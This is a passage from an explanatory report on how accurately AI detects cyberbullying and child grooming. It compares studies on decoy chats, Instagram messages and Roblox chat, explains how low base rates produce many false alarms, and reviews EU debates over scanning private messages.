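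*AI-powered detection of cyberbullying in short-form video content* reports a much smaller loss. Its detector, which combines video with text, kept an accuracy of 89.4% to 90.8% when the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. Its Matthews correlation, a measure on which guessing scores about zero, was 0.78 to 0.80, so the result doesn't depend on harmless videos outnumbering the rest. The researchers credit a component that checks whether the picture and the words agree. Similarity between the datasets may also matter, since in the Chinese test the model did best on Zhihu, whose language was closest to COLD's.

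A detector can become less accurate when the topic changes, even within one platform. One trained on arguments over gender, for example, may treat the vocabulary of those arguments as a sign of bullying. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic adversarial neural network for cross-topic cyberbullying detection*, try to prevent this by adding a component that guesses each comment's topic and training the detector to make that guess as hard as possible while still finding the bullying. They report that their detector outperforms existing methods on new topics.

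Even so, researchers publish results from a single dataset. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Healthcare and Mental Health Through Early Cyberbullying Detection?* (2026) does this, and acknowledges in its limitations section that the performance may not carry over to other platforms. *Language and context in cyberbullying research*, a review of research from 2010 to 2025, concludes that high accuracy within a dataset may come from "stable lexical shortcuts" rather than sensitivity to power, repetition or intent. The resulting errors also affect some groups of speakers more than others, as discussed in a later section.

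### What large language models change

Large language models should have the same advantages in detecting cyberbullying as in detecting grooming. They can take in a whole conversation, give reasons for a verdict, and work with few or no labelled examples. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* is a good test because it used teenagers' real private Instagram conversations, with a realistic share of harassment.

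The researchers tested Llama 4 Scout on 7,525 messages, 40 of which were harassment. They gave it each message along with the 50 before it and asked for a verdict and a short explanation. If the verdict was harassment, they passed the message and explanation back to the model with instructions to be more cautious. This cut false alarms from 156 to 109. They compared the result with a widely used toxicity classifier and with 30 conventional classifiers voting together.

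| Program | Harassing messages caught, of 40 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, two stages | 24 | 109 | 18% |
| 30 classifiers voting | 16 | 82 | 16% |
| Toxicity classifier | 13 | 135 | 9% |

The language model was the best of the three, but more than four in five of its flags were wrong and it missed 16 of the 40 cases. It tended to miss indirect hostility, including messages that insulted someone without making clear who. Its real performance may be a little worse, since the researchers refined their instructions to the model using the same labelled messages they tested it on.

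It is also unclear how well any program could do on this task. Two annotators gave the same label 97.2% of the time, but nearly all of that agreement was about ordinary messages. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.112, where 1 is perfect agreement. A third person settled the disputes, so the labels the programs had to match partly reflected one person's judgement.

Public comments are easier to label but still hard for models to judge. *Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus on 5,080 YouTube comments in English, Arabic and Indonesian. Two reviewers had labelled 1,334 of them harmful, with a kappa of 0.83. All three models struggled with sarcasm, coded insults and slang that mixed languages. Newer models have replaced these three and probably read sarcasm better, but better reading can't supply facts that aren't in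 the text, such as what happened at school that morning.

Models also differ in how readily they label text as abusive. Kath and colleagues cite research in which models trained mainly to follow instructions labelled too little text as abusive, while chat models trained on human ratings labelled too much. Two models given the same policy can therefore flag quite different amounts of text, so a platform that changes its model needs to retest its thresholds and instructions.

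### Training on invented bullying

Real examples of bullying are hard to obtain, so some researchers simulate them. In one experiment that Emmery and colleagues used, 200 teenagers aged 14 to 18 acted out bullying on a private social network, each playing a bully, a victim or a bystander. A classifier trained on these conversations reached an F1 of 0.67 on a small set of real messages donated by bullied teenagers. This result is encouraging, but simulating bullying still takes time and volunteers.

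Language models can produce many more conversations, much faster. In *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) compared their output with ten WhatsApp conversations, a total of 2,192 messages, in which teenagers had played set roles. The researchers call these conversations authentic, although they were also acted. GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 each produced 40 conversations from the same four scenarios, such as a shy student's dancing video spreading online. Each conversation had one victim, two bullies and eight supporters of one side or the other. When a model refused, the researchers repeated the request until it complied.

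The models got the outline right. Each role sent roughly the right share of the messages, and bullies gave more orders and made more accusations than victims did. The details were less convincing:

| | Teenagers | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullies' messages that were humorous | 13.3% | 10.7% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Messages from the victim's supporters that were humorous | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
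| Messages from the victim's supporters that defended or apologised | 24.7% | 71.0% | 99.1% | 80.7% |
| Extracts that human judges counted as bullying | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |

The teenagers who took the victim's side joked, gave orders and made accusations of their own, while the models' versions of them did little but defend the victim. Grok-2's bullies used 37.6 swear words per 100 words, compared with 8.7 for the teenagers. Llama 3.3 came close to the teenagers, at 8.9, and GPT-4o swore far less than they did. The teenagers' hostility was high at the start, peaked again around the middle and then faded. None of the models reproduced both that pattern and its strength.

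A program trained on this material might treat every joke as coming from the bully's side, or fail to recognize bullying that doesn't include a lot of swearing. People reading the conversations might not notice the problem, since three judges rated Llama 3.3's conversations 4.36 out of 5 for realism and the teenagers' 4.38.

Kazemi and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that classifiers trained on synthetic conversations do almost as well as those trained on authentic ones. Both findings can be true because a classifier can score well by recognising general insults, the most common type of abuse in all four sets of conversations, without learning how bullies and bystanders behave. Synthetic data seems useful for adding to a training set, but a platform should test the trained classifier on real conversations. The conversations in all four sets contain bullying, and each covers a single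 incident, so a program can't learn from them to recognise a campaign that lasts for weeks or to ignore banter between friends.

### From a score to an action

A platform can respond to a high score by deleting a comment, hiding it, showing it to fewer people, asking its author to reconsider, or sending it to a human reviewer. Schools that use monitoring software may receive an alert instead. The threshold should depend on the response. Deleting a harmless comment is a worse mistake than asking its author to reconsider, which takes them only a few seconds, so a platform might ask at a score of 0.70 but delete only at 0.95. Instagram has shown such requests since 2019, and a later section covers their effects.

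Kath and colleagues describe how a language model can also help after content is flagged, by summarising a long thread for the human reviewer and drafting the explanation sent to the user. For bullying, the summary may matter more than the score, because it can show the reviewer who started the exchange.

Other tools leave much of the work to the victim, who has to report, block or ignore the bully. The Instagram researchers tried to help more directly by having the model draft replies to harassing messages. Across 100 cases, three evaluators preferred the drafts about 80% of the time over the teenagers' actual replies, mainly for emotional support and for calming things down. They found the teenagers' replies more natural, though, and nobody has yet shown that the drafts would stop a bully.

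In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe material, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. For less severe violations, it would rely on users' reports before acting. It also said it would raise the confidence threshold for removing a post and mostly stop ranking down posts that might break the rules.

Meta's enforcement report for the first quarter of 2025 estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.07% to 0.08% of content views on Facebook, up from 0.06% to 0.07% in the previous quarter. The company attributed the rise to a spike in March. It also reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. A higher threshold would probably reduce mistakes even if the system were no better at telling bullying from banter. The rise in bullying is small, and one quarter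 is too short to show whether the new policy caused it.

Prevalence is also a poor measure of bullying in particular. When Meta introduced the figure in 2021, it explained that the figure counts only bullying that a reviewer can recognise without a report from the person targeted. Jonas's comments on Mia's drawing would probably not count.

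## How accurate are grooming detectors on real conversations?

The little evidence available from real users' conversations suggests that grooming detectors are much less accurate on them than in most published tests. Nearly all of those tests use chats between offenders and decoys, and the best detectors make almost no mistakes. Hamm and McKeever, for example, adapted a small version of Meta's language model Llama to the PAN 2012 chats, and it identified the offenders with an F1 of 0.99. None of the companies that report to the European Commission gives the share of groomers its software catches.

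### Average scores across studies

Leiva-Bianchi, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of machine learning methods in detecting grooming*, carried out a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. They searched for work published between 2012 and October 2024 and compared 11 methods. It is unclear how many studies they used. The abstract puts the number at 33, the main text at 40 reviewed and 26 averaged, and the table of studies has 47 entries. These are some of the averages:

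| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM (a neural network that reads text in both directions) | 95% | – | – | – |
| Gradient boosting (decision trees that correct one another) | 94% | – | – | – |
| Multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) | 92% | 81% | 78% | 0.79 |
| Support vector machine | 88% | 86% | 74% | 0.79 |
| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | 81% | 99% | 25% | 0.30 |

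The abstract presents the multilayer perceptron's 92% as the best accuracy, although two methods tested in fewer studies scored higher. Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues favour the support vector machine, which learns the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two categories. For every 100 grooming conversations, a detector with the support vector machine's average precision and recall would catch 74 and raise about 12 false alarms.

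Accuracy is as poor a measure of grooming detectors as it is of cyberbullying detectors, because a program that flags nobody is right nearly every time. On the 2012 competition's test set, this useless program would have been 99.88% accurate, less than a tenth of a percentage point below the winning entry's 99.97%.

Hamm and McKeever note that about 3% of the PAN conversations involve a groomer. A program that flagged no conversations would therefore be about 97% accurate, more than any method in the table achieves. The averages are probably lower partly because many teams tested on only some of the data or added other chats, which changes the proportion of grooming. Without knowing that proportion, a reader can't tell whether 92% is a good result. Precision also depends on it, and the next section covers platforms where grooming is much rarer than in these tests.

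The results also vary far more between studies than chance would explain. I², the percentage of the variation that reflects real differences between studies, was at least 95% for every method and above 99% for most. F1 scores for the support vector machine ranged from 0.98, in Cardei and Rebedea's work on the PAN chats, to 0.47, in a 2015 study by Cheong and colleagues of chats from MovieStarPlanet, an online game for children. The two studies differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that detectors fail on real platforms, but it is a bad sign that the lowest score came from the children's game.

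Of the 47 studies in the table, 42 used the PAN chats, the Perverted-Justice logs or both. The meta-analysis therefore mostly averages the results of different programs on the same few hundred offenders, all talking to decoys. Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues treat each result as a sample from a separate population, which makes the averages look more certain than they are. They acknowledge that few studies used other data and that the PAN chats, which date from before 2012, may not reflect how groomers write now.

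Some labels may also be wrong. Hamm and McKeever point out that the PAN organisers labelled chats by source, so some grooming on Omegle may be labelled harmless. If a detector correctly flagged such a chat, the flag would count as a false alarm.

### How decoys differ from children

In *The DVL in the Details*, a doctoral thesis comparing decoys with children, Ringenberg explains that decoys and police officers follow rules that children don't. They must not make the first contact, suggest a meeting or start sexual talk. They also want evidence, so they often respond positively to remarks that would normally be awkward or inappropriate.

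In decoy logs, the adult always brings up sex or a meeting, and the decoy posing as a child tends to play along. A real child may change the subject, stop replying or block the adult, leaving a shorter and messier record. A detector trained on decoy logs has probably learned their smoother pattern.

Decoy chats may also lack some of the worst behaviour. In two studies, Chiang and Grant reported that one offender used overt persuasion and extortion on real children. They found neither in chats with adults posing as children. *Do Perverted Justice chat logs contain examples of Overt Persuasion*, a research note, responds to these studies. The evidence from real children comes from only one offender, but if such behaviour is common, detectors trained on decoy chats may be worse at finding it. Hamm and McKeever found that their programs had more trouble telling grooming from ordinary chat when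 the offender's tone was negative than when it was positive.

Two studies from 2025 tested how well language models judge chats with real victims, with decoys and with police officers. Annotators had marked the chats for twelve grooming strategies, such as asking for secrecy, requesting images and giving personal compliments. Each strategy scored 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if fully present. The risk score for an excerpt of three or four messages was the sum of these scores.

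The researchers then sorted the excerpts into moderate, significant and severe risk using fuzzy sets, which allow an excerpt to belong partly to more than one category. The categories centre on scores of 0.2, 1 and 2, so a typical "severe" excerpt contains about two strategies within a few lines.

In *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) trained three models to predict the category, with a separate version of each model for each kind of partner. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models.

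| Risk level | Police officers | Real victims | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.83–0.84 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Significant | 0.46–0.49 | 0.39–0.43 | 0.26–0.27 |
| Severe | 0.53–0.82 | 0.68–0.74 | 0.67–0.71 |
| Overall | 0.70–0.71 | 0.67–0.68 | 0.59–0.60 |

The models did worst on decoy chats, mainly because of the middle category. Bihani and Rayz blame words missing from the models' vocabulary, such as misspellings and abbreviations. These made up 31% of the words in decoy chats, 27% in police chats and 21% in victims' chats. But the models did best on police chats, so missing words can't be the whole explanation.

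In *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025) trained a model to predict the risk score itself. The average squared error was between 1.2 and 1.9 for moderate and significant excerpts. For severe excerpts, it was 6.6 in police chats, 7.8 in decoy chats and 9.1 in chats with real victims. An average squared error of 9.1 means the model was typically wrong by about three strategies, and even the riskiest excerpts in the other study contained no more than five.

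Decoy chats were hardest for the models in one study, while severe excerpts from real victims' chats were hardest in the other. In both, the models tended to miss risky excerpts that contained no sexual or openly predatory language. Hamm and McKeever cite work by Cook and colleagues in which people identified groomers' strategies better than software did, even in the decoy logs.

Both studies tested each model on the kind of chat it was trained on, so they don't show how well a detector trained on chats with decoys would work on chats with children. Every excerpt also came from a conversation with an offender, so the scores measure how well the models grade grooming, but not how often they would mistake an ordinary chat for it.

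Researchers also get real conversations from young people who donate their messages. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Razi and colleagues on detecting uncomfortable or unsafe sexual experiences in Instagram direct messages, judged from young people's own perspective. That perspective helps because the recipient knows things about a message that an outside annotator has to guess. But Kaushik and Hasan warn of selection bias. People decide whether to take part, and a child whose groomer has persuaded them to keep a secret probably won't.

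### An audit of Roblox chat

Kaushik, Hasan and their colleagues recorded the public chat window in four popular Roblox games (Adopt Me!, Berry Avenue RP, Brookhaven RP and Royal High) during 2024 and 2025, without using decoys or volunteers. They covered the settings for players aged 9 and over and 13 and over. Software that reads text in images turned 336 hours of video into 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. It recovered about 92% of the messages in chat that the researchers had transcribed by hand.

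The players did not know anyone was recording them. A university ethics board approved the study, and the researchers argued that asking for consent was impractical and would have changed how people behaved. They replaced usernames with codes, removed personal details and ran all their language models on their own computers.

Roblox filters chat before it appears and replaces blocked text with hash signs, so the recordings show what got through. The filter had hidden all or part of 88,273 messages, about 4% of the total. To look for harmful messages among the rest, the researchers cut the chat into blocks of 50 lines and had two people label 2,000 randomly chosen blocks. They labeled 287 blocks unsafe and 1,680 safe, and excluded 33 that weren't in English. "Unsafe" covered grooming but also bullying, threats, sexual talk, self-harm and swearing.

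They then tested four language models on the labelled blocks, giving each model written instructions and a few examples:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 80.69% | 35.48% | 42.16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.04% | 31.39% | 71.43% |
| Llama 4 | 64.88% | 22.59% | 59.58% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.87% | 18.63% | 86.41% |

(The paper also gives gpt-oss-120b's precision as 31.93%, which fits its reported F1 of 44.13% better.)

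A program that flagged nothing would have been 85% accurate, better than all four models. The researchers chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for its balance of precision and recall. More than two thirds of the blocks it flagged were harmless, and it missed more than a quarter of the unsafe ones. As in the Instagram study, the researchers refined the model's instructions on the same data they tested it on, so it would probably do worse on new data. These figures also cover every kind of unsafe chat, so they don't show how well the model recognises grooming.

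For the test, any verdict other than "absolutely safe" counted as a flag. On the full collection, the researchers followed up only the blocks the model labeled "absolutely unsafe" and sorted them by the words in its explanations, which put 1,255 blocks under grooming. Reviewers read samples from each category until they stopped finding new patterns. They confirmed 54 of the 80 grooming flags they reviewed, or about two thirds, compared with 51 of 60 for bullying and harassment and 39 of 80 for sexual content.

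The blocks the reviewers read don't represent all 1,255, because the reviewers spread their reading across games and age settings to find different types of conversation. The two-thirds figure therefore doesn't show that the games contained about 850 cases of grooming.

They also had to judge from text alone, without knowing anyone's age. They counted questions about age and requests for a username on another app among the signs of grooming, but one 12-year-old may well ask another the same things. Some of the exchanges they describe, including pressure to send explicit images, are alarming no matter who wrote them. But grooming requires an adult, and the recordings rarely show whether one was present.

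Kaushik and Hasan describe their findings as a lower bound on unsafe chat because the model missed so much of it. That is reasonable for the cases people confirmed, but the 1,255 flags include false alarms and omit missed cases, so the true number could be higher or lower. The study also covers only public servers, while grooming often moves to private conversations.

The audit shows that Roblox's visible filter let through conversations that trained readers recognised as grooming. It doesn't measure Sentinel or the reports that Roblox sends to the authorities. A message can stay on the screen while an analyst investigates its sender, and a researcher watching the game would not see the investigation. Some of the recordings may also date from before Roblox began using Sentinel in late 2024.

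Kaushik and Hasan found that some users reworded messages after the filter blocked them. They also found that a small group of users accounted for most of the blocked messages, and inferred from this that Roblox largely judges each message without considering the sender's record. They recommended that Roblox judge whole conversations and watch repeat offenders more closely. They may be right about the filter, but Sentinel does consider the sender's record.

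### Yubo's figures

Companies can check their detectors against the decisions of their own moderators, which outside researchers can't see. The Interim Regulation, the EU law that temporarily allows platforms to scan private messages for child sexual abuse, requires companies that do so to report their error rates each year. Five companies reported for 2023 and 2024, and only Yubo, a social app, said it detected grooming. According to the European Commission, Yubo's moderators took no action on 20% of the cases its software flagged as grooming in 2023, and on 13% in 2024.

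Yubo's *CSAM EU Reporting obligations* (2025) gives an "accuracy rate" of about 87% for 2024, but this figure is precision. The Commission also calls it "accuracy" and then cites the 92% from the meta-analysis by Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues as if the two measured the same thing. The 92% also counts correct verdicts on harmless chats. Yubo's 87% should instead be compared with the 81% precision of the method that scored 92%, though that figure comes mostly from decoy chats.

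The biggest omission is the number of missed cases. Suppose a detector flagged only the ten most blatant offenders on a platform and moderators acted on nine. Its precision would be 90%, even if it missed hundreds of more patient groomers. Yubo confirmed 3,742 cases of child solicitation in the EU in 2024, but it doesn't separate those its software found from those users reported, or estimate how many both missed.

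Without recall figures, it is also hard to tell whether the detector improved. The share of flags that moderators dismissed fell from 20% to 13%, but the number of cases also fell from 2023, when Yubo suspended 6,780 EU accounts for soliciting or sexually exploiting a child. Yubo may have raised its threshold and so missed more groomers, or its software may have improved while grooming declined. The two years may not be strictly comparable either, since Yubo counted accounts in 2023 and cases in the other year.

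The error figure also depends on the moderators being right. A moderator might dismiss a real groomer because the messages so far are inconclusive, or ban an innocent user because the flag made an odd conversation look sinister. Yubo has other staff review samples of moderators' work. In 2024 it received about 31 complaints over child-safety bans in the EU and reinstated none of the accounts, but it judged those complaints itself. Like Google, Yubo doesn't publish how much it scans, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

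To estimate recall, Yubo's moderators would have to read a random sample of conversations, including ones the software had not flagged. Kaushik and Hasan did this with public chat, where about one block in seven was unsafe by their broad definition. Grooming alone is much rarer. If it occurred in one private conversation in 10,000, moderators would have to read about 100,000 conversations to find ten cases, and ten is too few for a reliable estimate.

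A less intrusive check would be to take the offenders whom children had reported and see how many the software had already flagged. This would miss the children who never told anyone, and their groomers may be the hardest to detect.

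## Why does scanning everyone's messages produce so many false alarms?

Almost all private conversations are harmless, so a detector that wrongly flags only a tiny share of them can raise many more false alarms than true ones. The ratio of false to true alarms depends on the detector's recall, its false-positive rate and the base rate of harmful conversations.

Call these r, f and p. Of all the conversations a platform scans, a share p is grooming. The detector flags a fraction r of those, which gives rp true alarms. The other 1 − p are harmless, and the detector flags a fraction f of them, which gives f(1 − p) false alarms. Precision is the true alarms divided by all the alarms:

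precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a platform scans a million conversations, 100 of which involve grooming, and its detector finds 80 of them (a recall of 80%). If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so only 0.8% of the flagged conversations involve grooming (its precision). With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and a precision of 7.4%. To reach the 87% precision that Yubo reported, the detector could raise only 12 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.0012%.

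The base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption. With recall held at 80%, precision changes with the base rate as follows:

| Share of conversations that are grooming | Precision if f = 1% | Precision if f = 0.1% | Precision if f = 0.0012% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 44% | 98.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 7.4% | 87% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 40% |

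At the PAN competition's base rate of about 3%, even the detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 71%. This is one reason test results look so much better than those in the table.

None of the companies that report to the European Commission says what share of its users' conversations is grooming. Counts of reports are a poor substitute. According to the European Commission, NCMEC received about 7,700 grooming reports concerning the EU in 2022 and 106,000 in 2024. Grooming is unlikely to have increased fourteenfold in two years, so much of the rise probably reflects changes in how companies look for it and report it. Roblox's figures give a very rough sense of scale. Sentinel helped staff make about 1,200 reports in half a year, while users sent roughly 1.1 trillion messages. That is about one report per 900 million messages, but a single report can cover many messages,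 and the figure leaves out groomers Sentinel missed.

Cyberbullying is more common than grooming, so its detectors have an easier task. At the Instagram study's base rate of about 0.5%, if a detector had 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, about 30% of its flags would be correct.

The false-positive rate is just as uncertain. The winner of the 2012 competition wrongly flagged 4 of about 218,000 innocent users, or 0.002%, but the test made offenders unusually easy to spot. Llama 4 Scout wrongly flagged 109 of 7,485 harmless Instagram messages, or 1.5%. In Kaushik and Hasan's test, the chosen model wrongly flagged about a quarter of the safe blocks of Roblox chat, though it was looking for every kind of unsafe talk.

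### A small risk, taken many times

If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations and its errors are independent, a person with 500 harmless conversations has a 39% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). With a false-flag rate of 1%, the chance is over 99%, and with a rate of 0.0012%, it is 0.6%.

False alarms tend to cluster on the same people, because a classifier gives similar scores to similar texts and one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. Suppose the million conversations belong to 2,000 people with 500 each. A false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false flags, which would land on about 790 people if scattered at random. But they might instead fall mostly on people whose ordinary habits the software tends to flag, such as a football coach who messages young players about lifts home. A hundred people might then get ten flags each.

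The 39% figure is therefore probably too high for most people and too low for a few. Clustering also makes errors harder to recognise, because ten flags on one account look like a pattern of behaviour but may be one mistake repeated ten times.

### What officials mean by "accurate"

Official documents on scanning confuse precision with the false-positive rate, an error that can change an estimate of false alarms by a factor of thousands.

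In its 2025 report, the European Commission wrote that Thorn's image classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". At a recall of 80%, both figures can be true only if about one in nine scanned items is abusive. At Microsoft's base rate of 0.00027% and the same recall, 99% precision would require a false-positive rate of about one in 46 million.

The 0.1% may come from an earlier document. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), written to support a proposed law on child sexual abuse, described a setting that gave the same classifier 99.9% precision and correctly explained that 0.1% of the flagged content would be harmless.

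EPRS's *Proposal for a regulation laying down rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2023), a study from the European Parliament's research service, then made the opposite mistake. It took Thorn's 99.9% to mean that the tool wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. For a service that carries a billion messages a day, 10,000 of them containing CSAM, it calculated 8,000 true alarms and a million false ones. If the 99.9% precision held on that service, there would be only 8 false alarms.

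Thorn's precision figure almost certainly wouldn't hold for everyone's messages, because it comes from bench tests, and precision depends on the mix of files tested. If 56% of the test files were child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the false-positive rate was about 0.1%, and the study's estimate of a million false alarms a day is right. If 1% were CSAM, the same precision implies about 8,000 false alarms a day. The Commission didn't give the proportion of CSAM in the test files.

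The most widely repeated figure for grooming has a similar problem. In an annex to the impact assessment, the European Commission wrote that Microsoft had reported an accuracy of 88% for its own use of its grooming tool, but not what "accuracy" meant. It could mean any of three things:

| Meaning of 88% | Result for a million conversations, 100 of them grooming |
|---|---|
| Precision | About 11 false alarms for every 80 true ones |
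| Recall | 88 of the 100 found, number of false alarms unknown |
| Share of all conversations judged correctly | 120,000 errors, nearly all of them false alarms |

This most likely means precision, the share of flagged content that is actually illegal. Elsewhere in the same document, officials put the accuracy of grooming detection at around 90% and explained that reviewers find that 10% of the flagged content is not illegal. Patrick Breyer, a critic of the proposed law, reported in *Leak on chat control* that, according to a leaked record, the Commission expected one in ten flagged conversations to have no criminal relevance.

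EPRS treated the 88% as recall. The EDPB and EDPS, the EU's data protection authorities, subtracted it from 100 to get a "12% failure rate", and thought it highly unlikely that companies could review so many false positives. If 88% is precision, that objection fails, because only about one in eight reviewed conversations would be a false alarm. But they are still right that when the vast majority of messages are innocent, even a very low false-positive rate produces a great many errors. The charity Terre des Hommes repeated the 88% in a factsheet as Microsoft's accuracy rate "before human review".

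Even when read correctly, the 88% figure is of little use for judging other services. Microsoft says each company that uses the tool sets its own threshold, so the figure reflects Microsoft's threshold and users. EDRi (2022), a network of digital rights groups, complained that the Commission had accepted the figures from Microsoft and Thorn without independent validation. EPRS noted that Microsoft had advised against using the 88% in EU policy discussions.

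### Ways to reduce the false alarms

Supporters of scanning reply that nobody proposes acting on the raw output of one classifier. The table applies some of their remedies to the million conversations, using invented inputs and starting from the detector with a 1% false-positive rate.

| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Higher threshold: recall 40%, false-positive rate 0.01% | 40 | 100 | 29% |
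| Second classifier just as good, with unrelated errors | 64 | 100 | 39% |
| Second classifier that repeats 30% of the false alarms | 64 | 3,000 | 2.1% |
| Scanning only a riskier 1% of conversations, containing 90 of the 100 grooming cases | 72 | 99 | 42% |
| The same, but with a false-positive rate of 5% in that group | 72 | 496 | 13% |

A platform can get almost any precision it wants by raising its threshold for flagging messages, if it accepts enough misses. This helps explain how grooming detection can be usable in practice despite figures like those above. EPRS concluded that the tools were not accurate enough for large-scale use. The European Commission replied that companies were already using them at scale, and that NCMEC had received more than 67,000 grooming reports worldwide in a year. This shows that companies can keep the number of flags manageable, but it doesn't show how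 many groomers they miss. In the first round of reports under the Interim Regulation, none of the five companies gave the Commission data on detecting solicitation in text.

Running a second classifier on the messages flagged by the first reduces false alarms to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Two programs trained on the same decoy chats will probably flag the same innocent conversations. A large language model that reads the whole exchange is a better second stage because it has information the first classifier lacked.

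**Pooling a user's history.** The same reasoning applies when a platform combines scores over time, as Sentinel does. If one in 10,000 users is a groomer and the detector is 80 times as likely to flag a groomer's conversation as an innocent one, a user with one flag has a 0.8% chance of being a groomer. Two independent flags raise the chance to 39%, and three raise it to 98%. But repeated flags for the same behaviour, such as the coach's messages about a lift home, add little new evidence. Pooling works best when the flags come from different kinds of behaviour, such as contacting many unknown children and then asking them to keep a secret.

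**Human review.** The European Commission wrote in its impact assessment that human review reduces the error rate to "close to zero". Review can remove most false alarms before they harm anyone, but at five minutes a conversation, reading the 10,079 flagged in the first row of the table would take 840 hours, to find 80 cases. Reviewers also make mistakes, and the base rate affects them as it does software. If they correctly upheld all 80 true alarms but wrongly upheld 2% of the false ones, they would pass on 200 innocent conversations along with the 80 real cases.

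Under the proposed law, a new EU Centre would check companies' reports before police saw them, though EPRS doubted that the Centre could handle the volume. Errors already get through. In 2024, prosecutors in one German state turned down about 2,300 cases against people who had done nothing wrong.

**Scanning higher-risk groups** is the only one of these remedies that raises the base rate, and in the table it outperforms the others even though the classifier is no better. The Commission suggested limiting grooming detection to cases with signs such as a one-to-one conversation, an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. The classifier would probably make more mistakes within this group, because a chat between an aunt and her nephew looks more like grooming than one between two accountants. The last row of the table allows for these extra mistakes, and precision is still 16 times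 as high as with no change.

It is hard to identify which users are children. Adults can pose as children, and EPRS cites the French data protection authority's finding that current age checks are intrusive and easy to get round. A platform that guesses ages from messages has to analyse everyone's messages before it can limit scanning to one group.

Scanning only risky services is a cruder kind of targeting. ECLAG (2025), a coalition of child protection groups, stresses that a court or independent authority would order detection case by case, and only where a significant risk remained after a service had taken preventive measures. If grooming were ten times as common on such a service as elsewhere, precision in the example would rise from 0.8% to 7.4%, but every user of the service would still be subject to scanning. The EDPB and EDPS objected that an order covering a whole service would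 be general monitoring in practice.

### Can anyone know the error rate in advance?

Vera Wilde of the Charité hospital in Berlin argues in Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (September 2026) that the debate mixes up two questions, one of which is who gets scanned. Scanning everyone means a low base rate and many false alarms, but better models, higher thresholds and more reviewers can reduce the problem.

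The number of false alarms also depends on what the software looks for. Developers can test hash matching because they have the list of known files. It would also produce few false alarms if its error rate is as low as developers estimate. At one false match in 50 billion, the figure usually given for Microsoft's PhotoDNA, a service with a billion images a day would have one false alarm every 50 days. No such list exists for new abuse images. Wilde concludes that the error rate for new material can't be established beforehand, "even in principle", and that no amount of research will change this.

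Wilde relies on a 1953 result by the statistician I. J. Good, who developed it with Alan Turing. It lets someone who has caught a few hundred butterflies estimate how likely the next one is to belong to a species they haven't caught, but not what that species looks like. The estimate also assumes that the population stays the same, but offenders change their behaviour to avoid detection. Wilde also cites research classifiers for seized images in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which had false-positive rates of 5% to 7% and flagged pictures of flowers, though their developers had deliberately accepted more false alarms to miss less.

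A detector's false-positive rate is easier to measure than its recall, because measuring it doesn't require examples of unseen abuse. A platform needs a large random sample of ordinary content, nearly all of which is harmless, and people to check whatever the detector flags. If a detector flags none of 250,000 harmless conversations, its false-positive rate is below about 0.0012% with 95% confidence. However, the test involves scanning private messages before anyone knows whether scanning them is justified, and its result will go out of date as people's language changes.

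Recall on new material is harder to measure. To estimate it, developers can train a classifier on images found before a certain date and test it on images found later. This test still leaves out images that nobody has found, which may differ from the rest.

Wilde distinguishes detection that can test against a list from detection that can't, and grooming detection is always the second kind because every conversation is new. But new wording isn't always a new kind of behaviour. Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues found the same few processes recurring across their 24 chat logs, so a detector may be able to detect grooming in a conversation it has never processed. That gives some reason to expect past performance to carry over, at least for offenders who behave like those already caught.

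Flags on text are harder to verify than flags on images. The Commission points out that sharing CSAM is illegal whatever the context, so a trained analyst can usually tell whether an image flag was right. With grooming, two careful reviewers can read every message and still disagree about whether an alarm was false.

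## What happens after a message is flagged?

A flag leads to a police investigation only after several people have reviewed it. A reviewer at the platform first decides whether the conversation looks like grooming. If it does, the platform sends a report to NCMEC, which decides how urgent it is and which country's police should get it. The police then decide whether to open a case.

### At the platform

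Suppose a man has been messaging children he doesn't know on a gaming platform, and his score passes the threshold. Probably nobody has read his messages until then. On Roblox, one of the company's analysts would now investigate the account, and on Yubo a moderator would.

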